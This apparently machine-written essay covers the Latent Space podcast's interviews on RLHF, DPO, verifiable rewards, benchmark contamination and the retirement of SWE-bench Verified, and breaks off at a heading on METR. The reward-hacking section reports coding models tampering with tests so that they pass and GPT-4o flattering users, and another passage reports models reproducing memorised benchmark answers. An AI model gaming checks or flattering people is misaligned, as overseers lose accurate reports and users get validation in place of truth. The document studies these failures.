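# Latent Space interviews on RLHF, model evaluation and interpretability, hosted by Shawn Wang (swyx)

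## The podcast, its audience and how swyx questions researchers

Latent Space is a podcast and newsletter about artificial intelligence for people who build software with it. Its hosts are Shawn Wang, a Singaporean developer and writer in San Francisco who goes by swyx (pronounced "swicks"), and Alessio Fanelli, a former partner at the investment firm Decibel who now runs his own company, Kernel Labs. The newsletter began in 2022 and the podcast in 2023. In its podcast listing, Latent Space describes itself as "by and for AI Engineers" and reports over 10 million readers and listeners for 2025. Much of the podcast consists of interviews with founders about their products. The hosts also interview researchers who train language models, test them or study how they work internally, and some of these researchers do this work because they worry about the harm the models could cause.

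### swyx and the "AI engineer"

swyx does not come from machine-learning research. According to AI Engineer's *swyx*, a profile from the conference company he runs, he traded derivatives at Standard Chartered and analysed technology shares at a hedge fund before he set out to learn programming seriously in 2017. After a short spell as a software engineer he spent years in developer relations, the job of explaining a company's tools to outside programmers, at Netlify, Amazon Web Services, Temporal and Airbyte. He has written about chances to join an AI lab that he missed and about a deep-learning education he did not pursue. His best-known advice from before the podcast, a 2018 essay on learning in public, urges developers to publish their notes while they are still confused, partly so that people who know better will correct them. He interviews in much the same spirit.

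In June 2023, swyx gave the show's intended listener a name in Latent Space's *The Rise of the AI Engineer*. He uses "AI engineer" to mean a software engineer who makes products with models trained by others. He wrote that tasks that took a research team five years in 2013 now needed "API docs and a spare afternoon". His case rested largely on numbers. He estimated that the world had about 5,000 language-model researchers and about 50 million software engineers, so most of the people who turned models into products would have to be software engineers. He added that the makers of these models do not fully know what the models can do, so outsiders can find uses by spending time with the models.

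The essay fits a little awkwardly with the research interviews. In it, swyx guaranteed that none of the effective AI engineers he had named knew PyTorch, the standard library for training neural networks, and he compared reading the founding paper on transformers to studying the schematics of a Model T before learning to drive. It is not obvious why this audience would listen to 85 minutes on reinforcement learning. But he also granted that fundamentals help people find capabilities that are not yet common knowledge, and he put evaluating models first among the difficulties of the new job.

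Swyx soon met that difficulty himself with smol developer, a program he released in 2023 that generated a codebase from a written specification. He retested it a week after his first experiments, using the same agent and model endpoints, and it could no longer do what had impressed him.

swyx showed little enthusiasm for AI safety in the essay. He relayed the investor Marc Andreessen's complaint that public discussion of AI was mostly "hysterical fear and paranoia", kept up by professional "doomers". He was about as critical of "unserious accelerationists" who post about utopia without building any of it. He liked his own audience's mix of optimism and practicality.

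### His stake in the subject

Wang writes on his own site that he works at Latent Space, AI Engineer and Cognition. AI Engineer runs conferences, which have drawn more than 15,000 people in person, and he sells sponsorship through both the conferences and the podcast. Some conference speakers are also podcast guests. Joel Becker, of the model-testing organisation METR, gave a talk and a workshop at one of the conferences before he came on the podcast, and the notes to his episode open with a deadline for conference submissions. Wang therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with interesting researchers, but no particular reason to want their results to come out one way or another.

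swyx's ties to Cognition are a bigger complication, because the company makes Devin, an agent that writes software on its own, and tests of coding ability are one of the main ways to compare such products. He joined Cognition in September 2025 and later became an adviser whose work includes evaluating coding agents. In *Advising & investing*, he names Cognition and Temporal as his largest shareholdings and gives Cognition's last public valuation as $48 billion. He has also backed a firm that publishes independent benchmarks of AI models, an open-source framework for evaluating agents, and several sellers of infrastructure for reinforcement learning. No description on his list fits an interpretability company, although one entry is unannounced. He writes there that portfolio companies are not guaranteed a place on the show, but concedes that his familiarity with them makes an appearance more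 likely.

This shows in the notes to a 17-minute interview with John Yang, the Stanford doctoral student who created the coding benchmark SWE-bench, which mention Cognition by name five times. Some of those mentions are justified, since few people paid attention to SWE-bench until Cognition launched Devin with a score on it. In mid-2026 Latent Space interviewed Cognition's co-founder Walden Yan, and the episode notes reported how oversubscribed the company's latest billion-dollar funding round had been.

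On another podcast, *The Cognitive Revolution*, swyx said in *AI:AM #4* (2026) that about half of the code that passes SWE-bench is "completely unmergeable", meaning that no maintainer would accept it into a project. He had an interest in this criticism, since the same segment presented Cognition's own benchmark, FrontierCode, as a test designed to always remain difficult. But Becker, who has no product to sell, had drawn a similar distinction on Latent Space four months earlier, between code that passes the tests and code that a maintainer would merge, and he thought models were probably weaker on the second. This supports the direction of swyx's claim, though the figure of one half deserves more caution.

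### Post-training, evals and interpretability

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. At that stage, it may well follow the question "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Spain?", because its training data contains plenty of quizzes. Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards, and it is meant to make the model answer usefully and behave acceptably. In one method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and developers train the model towards the kind people prefer. The notes to Latent Space's *RLHF 201* explain the appeal with an example: you may find it hard to write a poem, but you can easily tell whether you like somebody else's. The notes also caution that training a model to withhold instructions for a computer virus makes the knowledge harder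 to bring out but does not erase it.

An eval, or benchmark, is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. In *AI Fundamentals*, a Latent Space episode on the history of benchmarks, one host asked the other this physics question. A ball dropped from rest accelerates downward at 9.8 metres per second squared. If you throw it downward instead, and ignore air resistance, is its acceleration just after it leaves your hand the same, greater or smaller? The host answering (apparently swyx, since Fanelli had just called him "Sean") chose "greater". The right answer is "the same", because only gravity acts on the ball after release. A model had answered it correctly. A benchmark of this kind contains hundreds or thousands of such questions, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly.

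Companies also write private evals for their own products. Staff at the software company Notion told the hosts in April 2026 that they keep one set that models are meant to pass only about 30% of the time, to see where model abilities are heading.

Interpretability is the study of the computations inside a model that produce its output. Its more ambitious form is called mechanistic interpretability. When an eval shows that a model gave the wrong answer, an interpretability researcher wants to find the internal activity behind that answer, and perhaps to change it. Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* gives a deliberately silly example. Staff of Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability methods, found a pattern corresponding to Generation Z slang inside a model with about a trillion parameters. When they turned it up while the model was running, the model's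 style changed without any change to its instructions.

### Formats and episodes

The hosts first covered this material by teaching it themselves. Their 2023 episode on benchmarks had no guest and no news, and they introduced it by saying "We aren't experts, we are learning in public". One of them had stayed up the night before, following citations back from the GPT-3 paper to WordNet, a hand-built database of English words from 1985. Later that year they released episodes on datasets, the arithmetic of transformers and a technique for speeding transformers up, which remained favourites with listeners.

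That popularity led to the "201" episodes of 2024, in which an expert lectures instead of the hosts. Nathan Lambert, then newly at the Allen Institute for AI, had given a talk on RLHF at Stanford and wanted to record it again. swyx offered to record it for the podcast, so the episode has slides and the hosts interrupt with questions. Later that year, Clémentine Fourrier of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, lectured on benchmarks and leaderboards. Lambert returned in 2025 for a more ordinary interview. By then, the subject had shifted towards rewards that a computer can check.

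The hosts recorded a series of short "State of" interviews at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. Latent Space's *[State of Code Evals] After SWE-bench, Code Clash & SOTA Coding Benchmarks*, the conversation with Yang, is one of these. It covers about a dozen coding benchmarks and spends little time on each.

For interviews on interpretability, swyx brings in a guest co-host, Vibhu Sapra, who knows the methods better than a general interviewer. Sapra joined him for the Goodfire interview and for *The Utility of Interpretability*, with Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic. Swyx made a similar choice in January 2026, when he helped start a separate Latent Space podcast on AI for science and left the hosting to people with scientific training. The hosts recorded the Ameisen conversation about a month early and held it until Anthropic and the interpretability platform Neuronpedia had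 released free tools for the method discussed, which let listeners try it the day they heard about it.

The two regular hosts conduct the METR interview, Latent Space's *METR's Joel Becker on exponential Time Horizon Evals, Threat Models* (2026), without slides. Its notes refer to an earlier episode with OpenAI about flaws in SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of Yang's benchmark.

| Date | Guest | Subject | Format and length |
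|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, recorded in March | None | History of benchmarks | Benchmarks 101, 51 minutes |
| 2024 | Nathan Lambert, Allen Institute for AI | RLHF | RLHF 201, lecture with slides, 85 minutes |
| 2024 | Clémentine Fourrier, Hugging Face | Leaderboards and model evaluation | "201" episode |
| June 2025 | Emmanuel Ameisen, Anthropic | Tracing computations inside a model | Two-part episode with Vibhu Sapra, 113 minutes |
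| 2025 | Nathan Lambert | Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Interview |
| December 2025 | John Yang, Stanford | Coding benchmarks | "State of" interview, 18 minutes |
| February 2026 | Myra Deng and Mark Bissell, Goodfire | Interpretability in commercial use | Interview with Vibhu Sapra, 68 minutes |
| By February 2026 | OpenAI | Flaws in SWE-bench Verified | Interview |
| 27 February 2026 | Joel Becker, METR | Time horizons, threat models, developer productivity | Interview, 56 minutes |
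| April 2026 | Simon Last and Sarah Sachs, Notion | Building agents, including evals for a product | Interview, 77 minutes |

### How he asks

In these interviews, swyx often starts with a rough version of an idea and lets the expert correct it. With Goodfire, he said he loves "what is" questions and had Sapra define interpretability in front of two people who work in the field, "and then they can correct us". Sapra said that you form a hypothesis about what happens in a model between input and output, test it with one of several tools, and perhaps adjust what you find. Bissell approved, warned that fifty people in the field would give fifty answers, then widened the definition to cover the whole process of making a model, including its training. Newcomers hear a simple definition first, then what the specialist thinks is missing from it.

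Swyx's method of questioning depends on guests who are willing to object, as Becker was. Swyx introduced him as something of a superforecaster because he had ranked first in profit on the prediction market Manifold. Becker said he wasn't one. He had won mostly on a single market about charitable donations, which he moved by donating.

swyx also ties a new technique to something his listeners have already lived through. While Deng was describing the side effects of post-training, he broke in "just to anchor this for people" and brought up the episode in 2025 when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model flatter its users. He went on to suggest that working with Goodfire would have prevented it. Deng agreed, and the conversation moved on without anyone offering evidence. As an illustration the example is excellent, but it also did some of the company's selling for it.

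Swyx compared METR's measurements to story points, the unit in which many software teams estimate the size of a job. METR rates a task by how long a skilled human needs for it, and swyx told Becker, "your hour is a story point". The comparison makes clear that the number describes the task, not how long the model spends on it. Becker says people often confuse the two. But a story point is a team's guess before the work starts, whereas METR's figures are based on human working time.

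Then there is the request for the unofficial version. Deng opened with Goodfire's standard line, that it is a research lab using interpretability to "understand, learn from, and design AI models". swyx replied that there is always an official description and asked for one that "resonates more with a different audience". Bissell's answer was still fairly polished, but it was more concrete: the company wants the methods out of the laboratory and working in high-stakes industries. Two years earlier swyx had asked Lambert, in the same vein, what people should know about him that was not obvious from LinkedIn. (He runs very long distances.)

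### Transcripts and show notes

The published transcripts were partly produced by speech-recognition software and should be read with care. In Latent Space's METR episode, the organisation's name appears as "meter" and also as "meta", which makes a sentence about METR's staff writing test tasks seem to be about the owner of Facebook. SWE-bench appears as "swyx bench", and Anthropic as "philanthropic" in a passage about which companies had the best model in 2025.

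Other transcript errors attribute words to the wrong speaker or change their meaning. The Goodfire transcript credits swyx with remarks about being a member of Goodfire's technical staff and finding its office, which must be Deng's. It also quotes swyx as saying that OpenAI "wouldn't have avoided" GPT-4o's flattery problem with Goodfire's help, but the context makes it nearly certain that he said the opposite. Some of its chapter titles were clearly generated automatically too. One is "404 Not Found Explained", and another includes the word "Conclusion" but comes 20 minutes into a 68-minute episode. The 2023 benchmark transcript has no speaker labels. Any important quotation is best checked against the recording.

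The show notes are unsigned. swyx edits Latent Space and may write many of them, but a phrase such as "doomer chart porn", from the notes on METR's best-known graph, is the show's and not necessarily his. Claims in the notes can also be stronger than the guest's. The notes for the METR episode call the developer Quentin Anthony "the ONLY productive participant" in METR's trial of AI coding tools. When the hosts said much the same in the interview, Becker replied that he had questions about that, because the trial did not measure individual developers very precisely.

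## Nathan Lambert on RLHF and verifiable rewards

Nathan Lambert came to RLHF from robotics. He did a doctorate at Berkeley on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a numerical reward, and later started the RLHF team at Hugging Face. In the lecture he recorded for Latent Space in January 2024, he acknowledged how little anyone understood the method. He told the hosts that he tries to redo the talk every six or twelve months, and that each time "we have a bit of better way of saying what we don't know".

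### RLHF step by step

The first step is instruction tuning. Developers take a model that can only continue text and train it on questions paired with good answers, such as posts from the programming site Stack Overflow. The model still learns by predicting the next piece of text. Lambert thought this step was the most useful for most people, because it needs little computing power and a person can write the examples by hand.

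Next, a labeler compares two answers to the same prompt on a scale, often from 1 (A is far better) to 8 (B is far better). Researchers had also tried asking labelers to rate each answer from 0 to 10, but Lambert said this mostly failed, while comparisons "happened to work".

Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which is a language model with its last part altered so that it outputs a single number for an answer. To connect these numbers with people's choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s. If answer A has the score r_A and answer B has the score r_B, then

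P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the scores are 2 and 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives a 73% chance that a labeler prefers A. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, because only the difference counts. Training then minimizes this loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is 0.31 if the labeler chose A and 1.31 if the labeler chose B. The training step changes the scores more when the labeler chose B.

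In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the scores. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, gives the objective, which in words is

objective = expected reward − β × KL(new model, reference model)

The reference model is the instruction-tuned model from the first step. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model has moved from it. It is the average, over answers sampled from the new model, of the log probability the new model assigns to an answer minus the log probability the reference model assigns to it. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence.

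For example, suppose the reference model gives answers A and B half the time each, their rewards are 2 and 1, and β is 1. Leaving the model unchanged gives an expected reward of 1.5 with no penalty. A model that always gives A gets a reward of 2 but incurs a penalty of 0.69, for a total of 1.31, which is worse than not training. The best model gives A 73% of the time and totals 1.62. If β is only 0.1, the best model gives A almost every time.

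Lambert explained in 2024 that the penalty is used because preference data are scarce. Without it, the model can overfit to whatever labelers happened to like, down to punctuation and odd tokens. He said little had been published on this, but plenty of people knew that without the penalty "it just doesn't work at all".

### Agreement, cost and advice to startups

Developers test a reward model on pairs of answers that people have already judged, counting how often it gives the preferred answer the higher score. In January 2024 the usual figure was 65 to 75%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Inconsistent labels are part of the problem. Lambert put human agreement at 60 to 70% and GPT-4's at about 80%. He thought disagreement between labelers should be informative, but did not believe anyone used it.

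swyx reminded him of an estimate he had made when Meta released Llama 2 in 2023: $3 to 6 million for computing and $20 to 30 million for preference data. Lambert said the data figure was too high by a factor of four, because he had confused prompts with data points. Each turn of a conversation counts as a data point, so the 1.5 million that Meta reported might come from only 400,000 prompts. His revised figure was $6 to 8 million, "if not more". All of these are an outsider's estimates. swyx added a price comparison that explains why so many developers had already switched to synthetic preferences: about $10 for one human data point, against a tenth of a cent for one from OpenAI's model.

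Lambert did not recommend RLHF to most startups unless it gave them a clear advantage in their niche. He thought instruction tuning could do most of what a small company needed. Before simpler methods arrived, he would have wanted a team of at least five people for RLHF.

### Utility theory and Arrow's theorem

Lambert had co-written a paper on the assumptions behind RLHF, and his *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method back to economics, philosophy and optimal control. One idea he raised on the podcast was the von Neumann-Morgenstern utility theorem, which was new to swyx. Lambert described it as a way to weight "different probabilities of different people" and as the foundation of utilitarianism. The show notes summarize it as the claim that there is usually a function measuring a person's best decision.

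The theorem concerns only one person choosing between gambles with known odds, and it has four conditions. The person can compare any two gambles. If they prefer one gamble to a second and the second to a third, they prefer the first to the third. If they rank three gambles, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good to them as the middle one. And if they prefer one gamble to another, mixing both with a third in the same proportion doesn't change that preference. If all four conditions hold, one can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The numbers are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

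The theorem does not establish that real people meet its conditions, and experiments since the 1950s have found that they often don't. It also provides no way to combine two people's utilities. Utilitarianism predates the theorem by well over a century. RLHF further assumes that people's choices are random in the particular way the Bradley-Terry formula describes, which does not follow from the theorem.

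swyx went straight for the missing part. RLHF assumes that you can add up the preferences of different people, he said, and there is a theorem against that. The transcript prints it as "error impossibility", but he meant Arrow's impossibility theorem. The economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. He asked that the group prefer A to B whenever everyone does, that its ranking of A and B depend only on how individuals rank those two, and that no single person's ranking always win. He proved that no rule can do all of this.

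"Do we just ignore it?" swyx asked. "We just, yeah, just aggregate," said Lambert. He defended this by saying that the labs try to model preferences about correctness and style, not contestable ones, and that companies would not want to do otherwise.

Just aggregating labelers' rankings can hide a cycle in their preferences without anyone deciding how to resolve it. Suppose one labeler ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward model has to give each answer one score, and the scores that best fit these votes are all equal. The model would therefore predict an even split between A and B, although two thirds of the labelers prefer A.

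Lambert's reply works for correctness. If there is a right answer, labelers who disagree are making mistakes, and averaging is a sensible way to reduce them. The reply is much weaker for safety. In the same lecture, he explained that labs train models away from harmful answers by having labelers prefer something more benign, "whether or not you agree with the company's definition of harms". That preference is contestable, so labs write long instructions telling labelers what to rank above what, and the company's ranking largely replaces the labelers' own. This gets around Arrow's theorem by giving up the condition that no one party decides, and it seems fairer to say so than to say that nothing contested is at stake. In 2024 the reply also seemed to hold for style, but it turned out not to.

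### Constitutional AI and weak-to-strong generalization

Human labels are expensive, so Anthropic proposed in 2022 that a model do much of the judging, following a written list of principles it called a constitution. swyx described this as a second model checking the first model's outputs against the constitution, and invited Lambert to correct him. Lambert said most people pictured it that way, and that he had too until he looked at how the paper did it.

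The method has two stages. In the first, a model critiques and revises answers against the principles, and developers use the revised answers for instruction tuning. In the second, a model sees two answers and one principle, chosen at random from about 30, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. Developers save the pair and the choice, but not the principle, and proceed with ordinary RLHF. No step checks whether the finished model satisfies any given principle. The principles influence the model only on average, over many comparisons, which Lambert found "way less explicit" than he had expected. He also guessed that Anthropic had changed its method since the paper.

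This is why he said that Claude's constitution "doesn't mean the model believes these things". In his view, training makes the model prioritize them, and it is unknown whether it does more than that. He also complained that companies tell labelers to reward honesty or factuality, but hardly anyone checks whether the trained model became more honest or factual. He suggested removing all the comparisons in which a labeler had flagged a made-up claim, retraining, and seeing what changed. That experiment would show how a set of labels affects the model's behaviour, but not what the model believes.

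swyx then asked about weak-to-strong generalization, which OpenAI had just published. The worry behind it is that people will one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. OpenAI's researchers imitated that situation with two models: they let a weak one, GPT-2, label the training data for a strong one, GPT-4, and measured whether the strong model could do better than its teacher. (The transcript has the roles muddled.) Lambert had not read the paper. He had seen people dismiss it as safety-washing because it relied on a model as old as GPT-2, and he wished the team would explain more concretely how it fitted together.

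The hosts and Lambert saw a connection between the two ideas, since both replace human judgement with a model's where human judgement is no longer enough. But they most liked how Anthropic presented constitutional AI. swyx had praised Anthropic for describing it as a Pareto improvement, meaning that the model became more helpful without becoming more harmful. A little later, he and Lambert agreed that this framing "steers the debate away from X risk" (existential risk) and towards making models more useful, a goal everyone can support. The transcript attributes the remark to Lambert, but its speaker labels are unreliable in this stretch.

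The framing is a shrewd way to interest software engineers, and it is accurate about what Anthropic had measured. But it leaves out the reason for the weak-to-strong experiment. Even if a model is more helpful and no more harmful in every case people can judge, that tells you little about the cases they can't.

### Direct preference optimization

DPO was only months old when Lambert recorded the lecture. It trains on the same preference pairs but without a separate reward model. At a conference, swyx had asked its inventors to explain it, and he said they pointed at their poster and told him to stare at the equation.

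The equation rests on a known fact about the RLHF objective. For a given reward and a given β, the best possible model takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(reward/β), and rescales the results to add up to one. Run this backwards and the reward of an answer is β times the log of (new probability / old probability), plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between rewards, so the extra term cancels. One can therefore put the language model's own probabilities where the reward model's scores used to be:

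loss = −log sigmoid(β log(new_chosen / old_chosen) − β log(new_rejected / old_rejected))

In the earlier example, the best model raised A from 50% to 73% and lowered B to 27%. With β at 1, log(0.73/0.5) − log(0.27/0.5) comes to 1, which is the gap between the original scores.

swyx compared DPO to FlashAttention, an equivalent replacement that is simply faster and cheaper. Lambert didn't accept this. With a separate reward model, a lab can train it on one set of prompts, test it, and then use it to train the language model on another set. DPO does everything in one update, so that control is gone, and he suspected it might matter most to the labs with the most to spend. Rumour had it that the older methods could still produce a better best model.

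Lambert predicted that DPO would still dominate open releases for the next six months. His own institute had applied someone else's DPO settings to a 70-billion-parameter model and got a good result on the first run. The prediction held up. In his 2026 lecture, Lambert describes 2024 as the year DPO dominated open models, and he estimates that it reaches about 80% or more of the full method's final performance.

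### A check instead of a score

Lambert returned in July 2025, for Latent Space's *The RLVR Revolution* (2025), to discuss reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which doesn't use learned scores. Instead, the developer writes a function that checks whether the model's output is right. For a maths problem, the function compares the final answer with the known one, and for code it runs the tests. Lambert's team named the method in its 2024 paper on Tülu 3, an open recipe for post-training. They had been thinking about a remark by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that everyone "just does RL on outputs". They nearly called the method "RL from ground truths", but code can be checked without comparing it to one true answer.

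Checking one answer is simple, but tool use is much harder, as Lambert explained with the example of a model that searches the web. What it should do next depends on what the last search returned, and the reward arrives only after a long series of such steps. Prompting a model to search is easy. Teaching it through reinforcement that searching is worthwhile is harder, because a few fruitless searches early in training can make it stop using the tool. Lambert was impressed that OpenAI's o3 would keep going through dozens of failed attempts, which his team had not managed to reproduce.

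Some tasks also have no result that can be checked at the end. If a model writes a long research report, the obvious way to reward it is to ask people which of two reports is better, which Lambert called "RLHF again". He thought OpenAI had probably trained its research agent on many smaller tasks of finding and editing information, which have checkable results. One could also introduce tools gradually as tasks get harder, but then the training run needs an automatic signal for when to add the next one.

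This is partly why Lambert was still writing a book about RLHF. He thought verifiable rewards might be solved one day, with a standard recipe for any problem that has a right answer. But "RLHF can never be solved," he said. He compared it to Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models and nobody can reach the top score.

### Models that game the reward

Over-optimization means the reward keeps rising while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. Lambert told the hosts that every period of reinforcement learning has had its own version. In simulated control tasks, a cheetah that was supposed to run learned to cartwheel instead and collected enormous rewards. In RLHF, a model at Hugging Face ended up writing "JavaScript" over and over. With verifiable rewards, coding models tamper with the tests. A Python test can consist of the single word "pass", which does nothing, so the test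 never fails.

Fanelli had noticed a subtler case in his own work. Coding agents kept adding conditions so that a program would run even when a required setting was missing. A good engineer would want it to stop with an error. Fanelli blamed the agents' training. Lambert thought the problem could be fixed, and said that labs were accepting small losses in usability for massive gains in performance. But he admitted that whether code is easy to maintain "almost feels like a human preference type" of question, which a test can't determine.

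In *Lecture 9*, Lambert teaches a 2023 experiment by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton as the standard demonstration for RLHF. The researchers used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimized language models against the smaller ones. The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose at first and then fell. The fall came later and was more gradual when the small model was bigger.

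OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and withdrew it on the 28th because the model would validate almost anything, including a user's claim to feel like both a god and a prophet. OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and this outweighed the main rewards. The update did well on ordinary benchmarks, and users in trials preferred it. Some expert testers said it felt off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have blocked the release.

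The case supports Lambert's warnings about learned rewards, but it also counts against his 2024 answer to swyx. He had treated style as the uncontroversial part of human preference. Flattery is largely a matter of style, and here the combined preferences of many users produced a model that OpenAI itself judged unacceptable. It is less certain why the thumbs signal prevailed. Lambert suggests that reinforcement learning moves whichever objective is easiest to move, but he calls this an intuition.

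Lambert is not quite consistent about whether verifiable rewards prevent reward hacking. His *Lecture 5* says that maths and code give unambiguous rewards and avoid the reward hacking of RLHF, but his later lecture on over-optimization describes models exploiting graders and test software on such tasks. This can happen because code that doesn't work can still pass an unambiguous test. The later lecture is closer to what he told swyx.

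On the podcast, Lambert suggested addressing this through reward design, by giving partial credit for partly correct work and a slight penalty for cheating "if you can detect it". The penalty does nothing about cheating that the developer never notices. Lambert also warned that reward design makes training on code far more complicated than training on maths, where the answer is either right or wrong. A developer who mixes the two has to decide whether partial credit in code is worth more or less than partial credit in maths, and each choice changes the model's incentives.

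### Published model specs

Near the end of the July 2025 interview, Lambert argued for model specs, documents that set out how a company intends its models to behave. OpenAI had published one, and swyx had closed a conference with a talk about it. Lambert called a spec much more useful than a constitution. Anthropic's constitution, as he knew it then, was an input to the training algorithm, whereas a spec describes the model the lab wants, including behaviour it has not yet achieved.

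Engineers who build on a model can read its spec to learn where the model is heading. Regulators, and anyone else, can use the spec to tell intended behaviour from a training error. Without one, an outsider who encountered GPT-4o's flattery could only guess whether it was intended. A spec would also give people something to test a model against, though it wouldn't ensure that anyone ran the tests. Lambert had found such a standard missing from preference training a year and a half earlier.

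### Lambert's view in 2026

In January 2024, Lambert told listeners that reinforcement learning was a small part of RLHF and that RLHF had not been shown to improve capabilities much. He has since changed his mind on both. He now teaches in his course that the preference stage of Tülu 3 improved maths and coding as well as chat, and in his March 2026 lecture he describes a general shift of computing power towards verifiable rewards. He says in the lecture that work on human preferences continues, but moves more slowly and gets less attention from the industry. In his book, he writes that reasoning models trained heavily on verifiable rewards still use large amounts of RLHF.

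Lambert thinks of post-training mainly as elicitation, in which the base model sets a ceiling and later training brings the model closer to it. He leaves open whether very large reinforcement learning runs could teach a model new abilities. His institute's largest such run, for the open model Olmo 3.1, took about 28 days on 224 processors, and the scores were still rising when the team had to stop.

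## Benchmarks, leaderboards and METR's time horizons

Over-optimization affects tests as well as training once developers compete on a benchmark. Clémentine Fourrier, who ran the Open LLM Leaderboard at Hugging Face, described seeing this there in Latent Space's 2024 interview *Benchmarks 201*. The leaderboard began when colleagues couldn't reproduce scores from published papers. By the time of the interview, her team had run about 7,400 models through the same tests, and startups were writing to thank the team for high ranks that had helped them raise money.

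### What makes a score misleading

Contamination means that a model saw the test questions, and perhaps the answers, during training. Fourrier gave the example of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. People score eighty-something per cent on it, partly because some of the official answers are wrong. A model that scores higher has, in her words, "learned to predict very wrong stuff". That inference is fair for the questions with wrong official answers, since the most likely way to match a wrong answer is to have seen it, but on the other questions a model might just be more accurate than people.

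swyx offered a rule of thumb for such tests: 25% is random guessing, 50% an average human, 75% an expert, and at 90% "you're cheating". He worried that any harder replacement for MMLU would last only a year. Fourrier's plan for that was "Leaderboard v3". Her team had just released the second version, with six harder tests, and some models moved as many as 50 places. According to the show notes, the likeliest reason was that their developers had overfitted them to the old tests or trained them on the answers.

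Prompt format and scoring method can also affect a model's score. A tester can include solved examples in the prompt or leave them out, and can take the answer from the model's text or from the probability it gives each option. Two labs can therefore publish different figures for the same model on the same test. A leaderboard avoids this by testing every model the same way.

Voters on Chatbot Arena don't know which two models they are comparing. The site uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn their votes into chess-style ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Fourrier called arenas "sociological experiments" because they measure what users like. The notes cite Anthropic research in which people sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. GPT-4o had a similar problem with flattery a year later. Another limitation of arenas is that nobody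 can rerun the votes.

Fourrier was most critical of using a strong model to grade other models' answers, and wanted people to stop. Model judges tend to favor answers from their own family of models, answers that come first, and long answers. They are also bad at scoring answers on a continuous scale. She advised anyone who insisted on a model judge to use a small open one, so that others could repeat the test, and to ask it only which answer is better. Lambert had found the same with human labelers. Ranking doesn't remove the other biases, though. A tester can shuffle the answers to cancel the preference for the first one, but a judge that favors long answers will still rank them higher.

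The episode's title ranks leaderboards above arenas, and both far above models used as judges. It doesn't mention paid human experts working from a checklist, which Fourrier considered a really good but expensive way to evaluate models.

She suggested that someone choosing a model use the rankings to find three or four candidates and then try them on the actual task. Lambert had given similar advice that January, when he said not to trust the numbers without talking to the model. Trying a model yourself has the same weakness as the arena, since you may prefer a wrong answer, but it tests the model on the work you need done.

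### OpenAI drops SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had created in 2024 from John Yang's SWE-bench. OpenAI researchers Mia Glaese and Olivia Watkins explained the decision in Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*. Each of the 500 tasks gives an agent a code base and a description of a real problem in it. The agent succeeds if its change passes tests that it can't see. OpenAI had hired nearly a hundred engineers to select the tasks, and three engineers reviewed each task. By 2026 the best scores were so close that swyx joked about a group chat in which the labs took turns raising the record by 0.1%.

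OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 49 tasks, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. For example, one set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description did not request.

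The show notes describe this as over 60% of the remaining problems being unsolvable, which is easy to misread. About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. A model that solved everything else would score about 84%, and the record was 80.9%. When swyx asked where the ceiling was, Watkins said it was hard to say, but that, without contamination, models might already have reached it.

There was plenty of contamination in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, it mentioned in its written reasoning a parameter from a later version of the software, which the tests required but the task description omitted. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question other models about the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix from the task's ID alone. SWE-bench Verified had acquired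 some impossible tasks by accident, but Yang had argued on Latent Space two months earlier that such tasks are useful in a benchmark, because a model that passes them must be cheating.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a harder test on which Google's Gemini 3 was ahead of OpenAI's own models. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later OpenAI audit, estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken too, and withdraws the recommendation. Scores on the public part had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Both benchmarks reuse tests that open-source programmers wrote to check one particular change, and such tests are often poorly suited to checking anyone else's solution.

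When swyx asked about the Preparedness Framework, Watkins described it as OpenAI's public system for tracking dangerous abilities in biology, in cybersecurity, and in automated research and autonomy. OpenAI had built SWE-bench Verified for the last of these, so coding scores help track risk as well as sell coding agents. Memorized answers make a model look more capable than it is, and unfair tests make it look less capable. The second error is worse if the score is meant to warn of danger.

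### How METR calculates a time horizon

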